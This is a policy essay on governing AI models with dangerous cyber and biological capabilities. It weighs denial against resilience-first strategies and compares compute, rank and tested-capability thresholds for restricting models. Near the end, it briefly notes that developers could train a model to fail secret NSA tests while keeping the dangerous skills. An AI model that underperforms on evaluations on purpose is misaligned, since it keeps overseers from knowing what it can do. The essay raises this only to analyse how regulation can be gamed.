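Toner also worries that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. In the worst case there would be no warning, no lag and no restriction left to apply, so N, L and D would all be zero and the exposure would be the full 12 months. GLM-5.3 is a mild example, because Z.ai got its large gains in exploitation by further training an existing base model, but it did that training itself and could have kept the result private. If a technique were cheap and published, anyone who had already downloaded a suitable model could use it.

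Developers can partly prepare for this before they publish. According to Commey, OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models under adversarial fine-tuning before releasing their weights in 2025. This means retraining a model as an attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become. Such a test covers only techniques the testers know about, so a cautious developer would withhold even a model that tested somewhat below the dangerous level, though the right margin is hard to determine.

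AI could also speed up AI research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's concern that models capable of accelerating AI progress could lead to the proliferation of other powerful models. If open-weight developers always stay one generation behind the frontier, shortening a generation from six months to two would also cut the time defenders have to prepare from six months to two. Some hardening would speed up as well, particularly writing patches, but a power company probably couldn't install equipment and train staff three times faster.

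### What supporters of lasting denial can answer

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Toner for 80,000 Hours, suggested that many people resist her idea because they don't believe good adaptations exist, especially for biology. If amateurs could easily create new pandemics, fighting each one might be so costly that preventing them would be the only workable policy. In the illustration, H would then have no end, and any temporary restriction would run out too soon. Wiblin mentioned a plan by Andrew Snyder-Beattie that might make society very resilient to pandemics, but he said it would take a lot of work and wasn't sure it would succeed.

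This objection is serious, and success in cybersecurity wouldn't answer it. Just Security argues that giving defenders early access suits cyber risks unusually well, because people can use a model that finds flaws to patch them almost as easily as to exploit them. Other dangers may need a different response.

Toner replies to Wiblin that the models will spread anyway. If she is right, the lack of a good defence makes the situation worse but doesn't make it possible to deny access. She also thinks people exaggerate how inevitable severe misuse is. Someone could drive a truck to a water plant and dump poison in after the treatment stage, or make a bomb from things on sale beyond airport security, but as far as she knows, nobody has managed either. Police work is one reason, and another is presumably that few people want to do such things.

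Those examples are reassuring about attacks that take little skill, but they are weaker evidence about attacks for which lack of skill is the obstacle, as it was for Aum Shinrikyo.

The best answer to Toner, I think, would be that denial doesn't have to last forever to be worth a great deal.

A ban on publishing the weights of expert-level virology models might fail after six years. It would still have kept those weights from most terrorist groups until then, which would be long enough if better vaccines and outbreak detection took five years. The ban would also apply to only a handful of developers at first, so it needn't intrude on ordinary people until much later. Toner's objections apply fully only to a government that keeps the ban after it has become both leaky and invasive.

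Toner's position is compatible with much of this. She opposes thinking mainly in terms of nonproliferation, especially for longer than a couple of years, but she supports limited delays. She reports that many advocates of nonproliferation want something similar when she presses them. They are often at least as worried about AI taking over as about terrorists, and they expect progress to be so fast that restrictions would only apply briefly. They want to delay open releases by a year or two, keep China from stealing American frontier models, and give defenders time to adapt.

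Toner thinks these advocates talk about hackers and bioterrorists because it sounds more respectable than talking about takeover. Listeners then reasonably hear a demand for permanent controls on everyone, and the two sides argue bitterly over a policy that few of them want. She thinks Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception and do mean indefinite denial. But they concede that nonproliferation isn't a permanent solution, so the gap may be narrower than she suggests.

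There is still dispute over what to do if the planned delay is nearly over and the hardening isn't finished. Toner gives no test for when society is ready. Since Tse and colleagues judge a release partly by societal resilience, a government that followed them could tie the end of a restriction to progress in hardening rather than a date. But if another developer publishes an equivalent model first, the restriction stops working that day, and the remaining hardening must be done while attackers have the capability.

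## The case for resilience first, with few restrictions

Attackers will often have a capability before defenders have finished hardening their systems against it. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, would plan for that from the start. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that governments should centre their policy on resilience and reject nonproliferation. They expect AI to spread through society slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet did.

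They acknowledge that slow adoption by businesses doesn't slow down criminals. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on how far policy can shift that balance. Someone who rejects their forecast can therefore still accept their policy. *AI is not normal technology* calls their reasoning from past technologies a non sequitur but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because a country facing an abnormal technology shouldn't slow its own defences.

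### Defending the target

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. An attacker uses AI to search social media for a company's employees, choose a target, write a personal email and exploit the stolen password. Most of these tasks look harmless on their own. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it is for marketing or fraud, because the plan that connects the steps is in the attacker's own code. Safeguards strict enough to block phishing emails would therefore block legitimate marketing emails too.

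Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong where attacks arrive: email filters, browser warnings, operating systems and staff training. They still support training models to refuse harmful requests, because refusals hinder casual attackers.

The example applies better to phishing than to building exploits. A request for a working browser attack is much less ambiguous than a request for an email, although professional testers also make such requests. Safeguards on a closed model could therefore catch more misuse. Safeguards do little on an open-weight model, as NIST, the American standards agency, noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

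Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups, and think three of them would help whatever happens with AI. The three cover general protection of institutions such as the free press, the expertise and transparency that good policy needs, and specific defences such as early warning systems and incentives for software makers to use AI. The fourth group includes open-weight releases, wide access for defenders, and several competing regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that policies in this group could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

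That readiness is worth less for open-weight releases, which nobody can take back, than for the other policies.

### Three marks of an extraordinary measure

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson praised the essay as one of the wisest pieces on AI and asked what would follow if it were wrong (Thompson, 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). According to Narayanan and Kapoor's summary, he answered that AI has dangers even its developers don't foresee, and that these justify extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

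They replied two weeks later in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also on the Knight Institute's site. Thompson hadn't said exactly what he meant by extraordinary, so they proposed three marks:

- The measure is precautionary. It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm. A ban on releasing a model falls on its developer and honest users, while the criminal is someone else.
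- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

A measure can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger its justification must be. The justification must also be stronger if a less restrictive alternative would work.

In 2026, the US executive branch used export controls to take Anthropic's model Fable 5 off the market, which burdened the developer and its customers. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) concludes that, until Congress acts, American developers can lose a flagship product with little warning. A law that banned only the publication of expert-level virology models would also be precautionary and burden developers, but legislators would have debated it and voters could punish them for it.

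The first mark, demonstrated harm, is hard to apply to catastrophes. Asking for it is reasonable for a run of expensive break-ins, but with an engineered pathogen, the demonstration might be a pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they don't say how large a possible harm has to be to warrant it.

They also point to earlier overreactions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government also limited exports of encryption software, sought access to private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the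 restrictions on encryption, which online banking now depends on.

Encryption is a convenient example for Narayanan and Kapoor because its main use is protection. A commenter on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, adds that encryption makes power harder to centralise, whereas AI may make it easier. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention dynamite as a counterexample, since terrorists' use of it helped bring about the FBI's surveillance powers.

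### The single chokepoint

Their practical objection to denial is that it is brittle, because it protects society only while dangerous models stay behind one barrier. A theft, a leak or a cheaper way to train models could break that barrier, and the damage would be greater if society had neglected its other defences.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that denial keeps 95 of every 100 would-be attackers from getting a capability, and society has no other defence. Five attacks succeed, but if the weights leak, all 100 do. Now suppose everyone has the capability, but an attack must get past four independent defences that each stop half of the attempts. About six attacks in 100 succeed, since 0.5⁴ is 0.0625. If one defence fails completely, the number rises to 12 or 13.

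Real defences are rarely independent, because a good model might help an attacker past several of them. Many hospitals also don't have all four. The same numbers also give a reason to use both approaches, since only about three in 1,000 would-be attackers would succeed against denial and all four defences together. Resilience is a reason to reject denial only if denial weakens the other defences.

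Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting the most capable AI makes society less resilient. Restrictions can keep defenders from using the best models to find flaws in their own systems, while determined attackers train their own models. If only a few companies may supply models, many products will depend on the same one, and a flaw in it will affect them all. Computer worms spread in a similar way in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Fewer researchers would also have the deep access to frontier models that safety research needs.

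Like Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor expect denial to become more intrusive. Nuclear nonproliferation needed a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, so a government that was serious about denial would have to extend restrictions from chips to open-weight models, then to public access to closed models, and perhaps to published research. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of denial where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every release or limit where AI researchers can travel.

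When attackers have to steal a model or fool its safeguards, the separate barriers in the plan from Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer the objection that restrictions are brittle. The objection is much stronger when a foreign developer publishes its model's weights.

### Bug-finding tools as a precedent

Narayanan and Kapoor's best historical example is automated bug-finding. Like Anthropic, they cite fuzzers, and they add symbolic execution engines, which find the inputs that make a program take each of its possible paths. For years these tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them.

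Attackers had the same bug-finding tools, but defenders could use them better because they had deeper access to the systems under test. Cyberdefence organisations also funded much of the development. The tools became a standard part of securing software without extraordinary restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask why language models would need a different response, given that society has already adapted to superhuman bug-finding once.

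They acknowledge that earlier transitions in computer security caused harm. When self-spreading malware was new, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor find it plausible that government help with security would have reduced the harm. The precedent is therefore better evidence about how cybersecurity turns out in the long run than about how the transition goes.

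In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic also expect defenders to come out ahead eventually. But they think attackers could have the advantage in the short term if companies release models like Mythos Preview carelessly, so they gave it to defenders first.

Their findings also show where the comparison is weak. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed. That flaw was not especially dangerous. A bigger difference is that a fuzzer produces a crash, which somebody with rare skills must turn into an attack. But when Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight, they had a complete, working exploit by morning.

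Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, gives reasons to think defenders will still win. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have more chips, and can check software before releasing it. Skilled teams of attackers can already break into any organisation they choose, so AI adds less to their abilities, while defenders who are losing have a strong reason to adopt new tools. He also points out that AI had been good at deceiving people for a few years without transforming crime.

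His argument about skilled teams doesn't cover unskilled attackers, who may gain the most. He also wrote in July 2026, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3. But under any of the competing policies, it would be useful to fix the problems he lists: administration pages exposed to the internet, accounts without multi-factor authentication, outdated software, and employees with more access than they need.

### The restrictions they accept

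Narayanan and Kapoor accept some restriction. They place voluntary testing before a model's release low on their scale, and say it could give defenders more time if companies and the government do it well. They call efforts such as Project Glasswing important but insufficient, and agree that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run. They consider export controls on chips modest, because countries often restrict sensitive exports, but doubt that these controls keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

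They oppose bans on open weights and continuing government authority over which models a company may release. Saxe goes further and wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models, because he thinks democracies running their infrastructure on Chinese models is a greater risk than attackers gaining some capability.

In June 2026, Kapoor also argued that governments should plan for advanced AI to remain widely available even if the United States closes its own models. Much American policy assumes instead that the country can set the pace at which advanced AI spreads.

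The usual objection is that Chinese developers keep up only through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) and would fall behind if American companies stopped it. Kapoor replies that American companies already hid their models' reasoning and Anthropic already barred Chinese customers, yet the gap did not widen. Chinese developers have made real advances of their own. Once one company shows that a capability is possible, others know what to aim for. People can also make an existing model more capable by retraining it, running it for longer or improving the software around it, none of which requires a new large training run.

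The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Kapoor. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports AISI's finding that the gap in cyber skills between open and closed models shrank during the year. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that two security firms found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at finding flaws. But one of the firms, Graphistry, suspected that its developer, Z.ai, had distilled it from two of those models. If so, better protection against distillation might slow the next such model. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes stronger measures against distillation that Anthropic introduced in October. Kapoor's evidence comes from the older measures, so it doesn't settle whether the new ones will work.

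Even if they do, Kapoor is still right that an American lead protects a hospital only if somebody uses the extra time to fix its systems.

### Whether government can deliver resilience

The executive can restrict a few companies with one order, but resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide funding, agencies to work together, and thousands of schools, utilities and small businesses to change what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government is bad at this. Procedures and veto points have built up over decades and weakened it. When they wrote, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on policies that both camps support, such as transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers.

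This is the most damaging objection to their position, because if society doesn't build the resilience, their policy amounts to just releasing the models. They had found a letter from members of Congress urging better coordination on cyber risks, but a letter doesn't fix any flaws. One commenter on their newsletter thought that if the solution was a functioning government, "we're absolutely screwed". Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* finds that Mythos Preview and other new models have sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair.

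They reply that denial doesn't remove the need for competent government. If it gains only a few months, the same unprepared institutions face the same attacks afterward. They also suggest measures that can start small, such as paying security experts to find flaws in products outside the technology industry, and using AI to test the defences of hospitals and power grids. This reply answers people who would only restrict AI, but it is less effective against those who would restrict it because the government needs longer to prepare.

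### Whether governments will restrict AI anyway

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks the argument may not affect what happens. States have always taken control of technology that threatens their monopoly on force, and in *Locked Down* he expects them to do the same with AI once the danger is visible. Officials worried about an attack will have little patience for the history of open-source security. He accepts that publishing models openly might be a way to deal with their cyber risks, but says this is "not a winning argument".

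Leicht describes a gradual process in which companies at first consult the government voluntarily, because they fear something worse and are increasingly worried about their own models. Officials then discourage open-weight models through purchasing rules and pressure on the companies that host them. Executive Order 14409 gives the government about four weeks to examine new models on a nominally voluntary basis. Narayanan and Kapoor had called a rumoured order of this kind mild. Leicht thinks that once the National Security Agency sees every model first, it will be tempted to drag out the tests.

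He also disputes that lasting control is infeasible. Governments failed to contain encryption because it was so easy to get hold of, but AI depends on large datacentres, expensive chips and government goodwill. A state could use the most advanced AI to monitor chips and watch for competing developers, but this would have to work on developers in other countries too.

Events in 2026 support half of his forecast. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cited two people who said the administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models. However, a White House official said the administration doesn't approve private releases. Leicht reports that officials stopped Anthropic from expanding Project Glasswing.

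Open-weight models mostly escaped restrictions. American ones were reported in August to be exempt from the new review guidelines (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Nvidia, Palantir and Meta had urged policymakers in an open letter to avoid "premature restrictions" (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened Chinese developers with sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. By mid-October, according to Zhou, the government had not put any of them on the list over distillation.

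The government thus tightened control over models whose developers can monitor them for misuse, but did much less about models whose use nobody can monitor. An attacker could download GLM-5.3 while a defender waited for access to a better model. This is close to the outcome Narayanan and Kapoor fear from restriction.

They don't really dispute Leicht's prediction. They warn that policymakers who fail to invest in resilience will be forced into more onerous and less effective measures. Leicht dislikes the prospect too, and wants Congress to legislate soon, civilian agencies to stay involved, and independent evaluators to share the work so that intelligence agencies don't control it all.

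Leicht disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about technical fixes. He suggests research into removing dangerous skills from open-weight models so that users can't easily train them back in. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor listed removing dual-use skills among the nonproliferation measures that they expect, with limited exceptions, to weaken resilience. If the research succeeded, defenders would lose some tools, but it might also persuade a nervous government not to restrict open models.

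### Poorer countries

Poorer countries can remain exposed to released models even after rich countries have hardened their own defenses. A country needs enough electrical engineers to recover from an attack on its power grid, and clinics, sanitation and reliable supplies to recover from an outbreak. Many countries lack these, and some also have armed groups that would like to attack the government. An American agency might judge a release safe because American utilities had prepared for it, but insurgents elsewhere could get the weights just as easily.

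Some defences spread easily between countries. When the makers of a widely used program fix a flaw, anyone who installs the update benefits. Countries can also buy protection, though they may then depend on foreign companies for it. Neither option makes up for a shortage of engineers or doctors. Poorer countries also differ greatly, and India could build many defences that a state in a civil war could not.

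Restriction has drawbacks for these countries as well. Prakash (2026), in *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, argues that India needs more open models for its security and sovereignty. His claim that Anthropic was exaggerating now looks weak, given what AISI and Epoch AI later found such models could do. But a country whose defenders are outside the trusted group gets little of the head start and is still exposed when the capability spreads.

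Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that denial also fails a country that needs ten years to prepare, because a delay of a few months would not help it much. But if lasting denial were feasible, it would help such a country more than it would help the United States, because that country would otherwise be exposed for much longer.

### How much delay to pay for

The resilience-first approach is close in practice to Toner's plan for adaptation buffers. Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor all expect dangerous capabilities to spread, want governments to prepare, and accept some delay. They disagree about how much a month of delay is worth.

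If a government considered a six-month hold on open-weight models that match Mythos Preview, Toner would want to know what defenders could finish in that time. Narayanan and Kapoor would require a stronger justification for a compulsory hold than for a voluntary one, and would ask whether the government could get the same protection by paying for repairs. The answer depends partly on how much of the most important software people can clean up with months of private access, and what will never get fixed, which Nathan Lambert asks in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. Six months could be very valuable for securing a browser, but would mostly just postpone an attack on a hospital that has no plan to replace its old systems.

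The two policies also burden different people. Delaying a model's release costs developers sales and keeps the model from honest users and defenders. The Stimson Center adds that gated releases can concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. Taxpayers, software makers and infrastructure operators pay for hardening. If hardening comes late, the most likely victims are the schools, hospitals and small agencies that Narayanan and Kapoor call under-defended.

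An AI company that releases a model early may bear little of that second cost. Legal liability could shift some of it to the company, but Narayanan and Kapoor have reservations about liability too, because it is often hard to prove what caused a harm and the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful development.

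## Compute, rank or tested capability as the test for restricting a model

Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept some limits on the most capable models, so every version of the strategy needs a way to identify those models. A government can measure the compute used to train a model, compare the model with its competitors, or test whether it can do something dangerous. The European Union and California use compute. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set a threshold that would rise with the best open-weight model. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how skilled at hacking a model must be before the government asks for early access to it.

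These rules impose safety duties, limit where weights may go, or give officials early access. None bans a model outright, but a government that wanted a stricter rule would have to use one of the same tests to decide which models it covers.

### Compute

A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training program then works backward from the error to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate:

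training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters count toward the estimate. The estimate leaves out some smaller calculations, but it is accurate enough to show which side of a legal threshold a model is on, unless the model is close to it.

Here are two invented models:

- A model with one trillion active parameters learns from 20 trillion tokens. Its training takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.
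- A model with 40 billion active parameters learns from 30 trillion tokens. Its training takes 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24 operations.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. The trillion-parameter model is above both thresholds, and the 40-billion-parameter model is below both.

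A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the EU's threshold. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, unless their model poses systemic risk. In California, the developer of a frontier model must publish information about the model before releasing it and report critical safety incidents to the state. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks.

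Both laws include ways to deal with their compute thresholds becoming outdated. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold itself. California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, though the legislature would have to adopt them.

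A compute threshold becomes outdated because developers keep finding ways to match older models with less compute. Suppose a model needs slightly more than 10^26 training operations this year to be able to help a novice attack a power grid, and that this requirement falls by two-thirds each year. It would be about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. California's threshold would miss some dangerous models within a year, and the EU's would miss some by the third year. As training runs grow, more models that can't help an attacker would also exceed both thresholds.

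The power to revise the number doesn't solve this, because Toner's two targets require opposite changes. The number would have to rise to follow the frontier, but fall to cover every model that can help attack the grid. With the lower number, the rule would by the third year also cover the 40-billion-parameter model and many others like it, whatever they were for.

A regulator also can't tell from a compute total what a model was trained to do. GLM-5.3's gains in exploitation came from further training. If a base model had taken 5 × 10^25 operations and such training added a tenth, the total would rise only to 5.5 × 10^25. Both laws count further training, but a regulator couldn't tell from that small increase that the model had become much better at breaking into computers. Running a finished model for longer on each problem can also make it more capable without adding to the total.

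### Rank

A rank rule restricts a model based on how it compares with others. For instance, a government could restrict the five best models, or every model better than anything the public can download. The Diffusion Rule was close to the second kind.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, issued a rule requiring a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), BIS used compute as a proxy for performance, and the threshold was roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) noted that no existing model met the threshold.

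The line moved because of an exemption. A closed model needed no licence if its training had taken less compute than it would take to match the best open-weight model. If M is the compute needed to match that model, then

line = 10^26 or M, whichever is larger.

While M is 4 × 10^25, the line stays at 10^26. If somebody then publishes a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the line rises to 3 × 10^26 without any action by BIS, and a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 no longer needs a licence.

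Law firms described M in slightly different ways. Perkins Coie described it as the minimum compute needed to train a model with equivalent performance. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* compared the closed model with the operations needed to train the published model. These descriptions would give different results if the published model's developer had wasted a lot of compute. A company unsure how to classify its model could use official guidance and technical opinions, or ask BIS to decide.

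On either description, the line followed the compute used to train open models and not their ability, so it would have adjusted well to bigger open models but badly to ones that needed less compute. Suppose a developer finds a much more efficient method and publishes a model that took only 2 × 10^25 operations but is as good as closed models that took ten times as much. M is then no more than 2 × 10^25, so the line stays at 10^26. The closed models still need a licence, although anyone can download an equally good model.

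A separate clause covered closed models built on open-weight ones. These stayed exempt unless the further training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of a reference total, whichever was higher. The two firms also disagree about which total this is. The hypothetical retraining above, at 5 × 10^24 operations, would have been far below this limit.

The Federal Register (2025) explains why the government wanted a moving threshold. Officials thought the risk of theft or diversion might be greatest for the most advanced models available at any given time. They also hoped staged diffusion would let people understand each generation of models, and develop safety measures for it, before the most advanced weights spread around the world. This staged approach is close to Toner's adaptation buffer.

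For some chip exports, BIS specified a buffer of about 12 months, or one generation. It set quarterly limits on how much computing power certain approved foreign companies could install in a country, and aimed to keep those limits that far behind what training the most advanced models would require. The limits were to grow eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. Unlike the line for weights, this schedule depended on a forecast, so the actual gap could have been longer or shorter than 12 months.

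The rule did not control published weights. Its datacentre security guidelines, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), exempted "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". American export regulations generally don't apply to published technology. An American company would have needed a licence to send a controlled model's weights to an Indian firm, and would probably not have got one. But it could have published the same weights for everyone, including the Indian firm, without a licence.

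Exempting closed models trained with less compute than the largest open model makes some sense as an export control. Once people everywhere can download a model, restricting a closed model of the same quality hurts its developer and denies attackers very little. But under this rule, no level of capability always stays restricted. If somebody published a large model with an expert virologist's skills, the threshold would rise, and closed models trained with less compute would become free to export. The threshold therefore depends on the capable developer with the fewest scruples. That developer may be in another country, so a Chinese company could have lifted an American export control by publishing a large enough model.

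Hendrycks and colleagues could not accept a rule like this for their most dangerous category, since they want to stop that kind of publication. Toner might find it more useful, because it concentrates on the models that only a few companies can make. But the rule would have done little about misuse through a developer's own service. It mainly governed where the weights were stored and who held them, and it put no new limits on using such a service from abroad.

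Nobody saw the rule's threshold for restricting models move in practice. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. AGORA lists the rule as defunct.

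### Tested capability

The third approach is to measure the dangerous skill itself. Section 3 of the White House's June 2, 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does this. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials.

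The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the two choose together. The order rules out using Section 3 to create a mandatory licence for developing or publishing a model.

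The 30 days come before trusted partners get access, which may be well before public release. This could shorten H, the time to harden in the earlier illustration, if the government uses the month to find flaws and prepare repairs. It could also lengthen H if it delays access by a month for companies that maintain important software.

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. The Next Web reported that the tests and the threshold are classified and the framework itself is not, though an official said this didn't mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would get the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported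 that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. A month later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) still listed which models it covers as an open question.

What the public knows comes mostly from people who attended or heard about a White House meeting on August 4. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a covered model has to meet three conditions:

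- It is closed-source.
- It has state-of-the-art capabilities.
- It presents national security risks.

The framework reportedly defines neither of the last two clearly. If the report is accurate, the administration has combined a capability test with a rank test. This would bring back the weakness of frontier targets, since a dangerous model could escape review just because more capable ones exist.

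The exclusion of open models is more serious. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported it. Axios adds that, by its own terms, the framework should not be read as restricting open models after their release. That is reasonable, but nobody can recall published weights, so a test before publication is more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 a few weeks after the meeting. An American company with an equivalent model could apparently have done the same without the NSA examining it first.

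One argument for leaving open models out of the review is that the government has no direct power over what Chinese companies publish, so slowing only American models could leave users with Chinese ones. Less than two weeks before the meeting, 25 companies and organisations had signed Nvidia's letter against "premature restrictions", and ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* lists Microsoft, IBM and Mozilla among them. Still, a voluntary test isn't much of a restriction. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and according to SiliconANGLE he wants safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. Anthropic competes with open developers, but his reasoning on this point is sound regardless.

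Smaller developers have a different complaint. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that officials had explained the framework to only a handful of companies. Companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model, or what would happen if they did. Some feared that being left out of a voluntary review would lose them customers to closed models that looked "government-approved". Others noted that an exempt company has fewer obligations and may find it easier to catch up. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether big customers, especially government agencies, start to ask for reviewed models.

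Critics who disagree about regulation in general also objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said that a rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge. The order calls the framework voluntary, but a developer that saw export controls take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June might hesitate to decline.

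### Timing, gaming and checking

The table compares the rules as governments wrote them or, for the June order, as journalists have described its framework.

| | Compute (EU, California) | Rank (Diffusion Rule) | Tested capability (June 2026 order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials apply it before release? | Yes, even before training | Yes, but a new open model can change the answer | Yes, once there is a model to test |
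| Can developers game it? | Yes, by staying just under the number | Yes, by publishing weights | Yes, by submitting a weaker version or publishing weights |
| Does it follow the danger? | Poorly | No, it follows the compute behind open models | Best in principle, but only for what the tests cover |
| Who can check it? | The developer exactly, outsiders roughly | Outsiders in part | A few officials, and developers they choose to tell |

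Compute is the only one of the three tests a regulator can apply before a model exists. A developer chooses the number of parameters and training tokens in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute training will use. A capability test needs a trained model, and the result can go out of date if the developer trains the model further. Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. Testing a near-final version makes the result more accurate but leaves less time to act on it.

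Late testing also means that a company may have used a model internally for months before anyone outside examines it. Nolan points out that many earlier proposals neglected internal use. The framework may reduce this problem a little, because during the 30-day review employees would reportedly have limited access to the model, which would sit in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it. These limits wouldn't apply to internal use in the months before the review.

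Developers can easily stay below a compute threshold. The developer of the trillion-parameter model could train it on 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion. The total would fall to 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold, and the model would probably be almost as good. A developer could also train a small model on a larger one's answers, so that much of the computation happens elsewhere. The AI Act counts computation used to produce artificial training data, but a regulator would struggle to trace that computation if the answers came from another company's model.

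Secrecy makes a capability test harder to game. If developers knew the NSA's exact tasks, they could train a model to fail them while keeping the same skills for other uses. A detailed list of what the NSA considers dangerous could also help attackers. These are good reasons to classify the tasks, but much weaker reasons to withhold the definition of a covered model or the rules for choosing trusted partners, since nobody can train a model to exploit those.

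Outsiders can't check the NSA's result, but they can roughly check a developer's compute. Suppose a company has 50,000 advanced chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40% of that in practice. Together the chips perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second, so a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would take six million seconds, or about 70 days. Someone who knew how many chips the company had and how long it trained could tell 10^26 operations from 10^24, but a regulator would need the developer's records to reliably tell 1.2 × 10^26 from 9.6 × 10^25.

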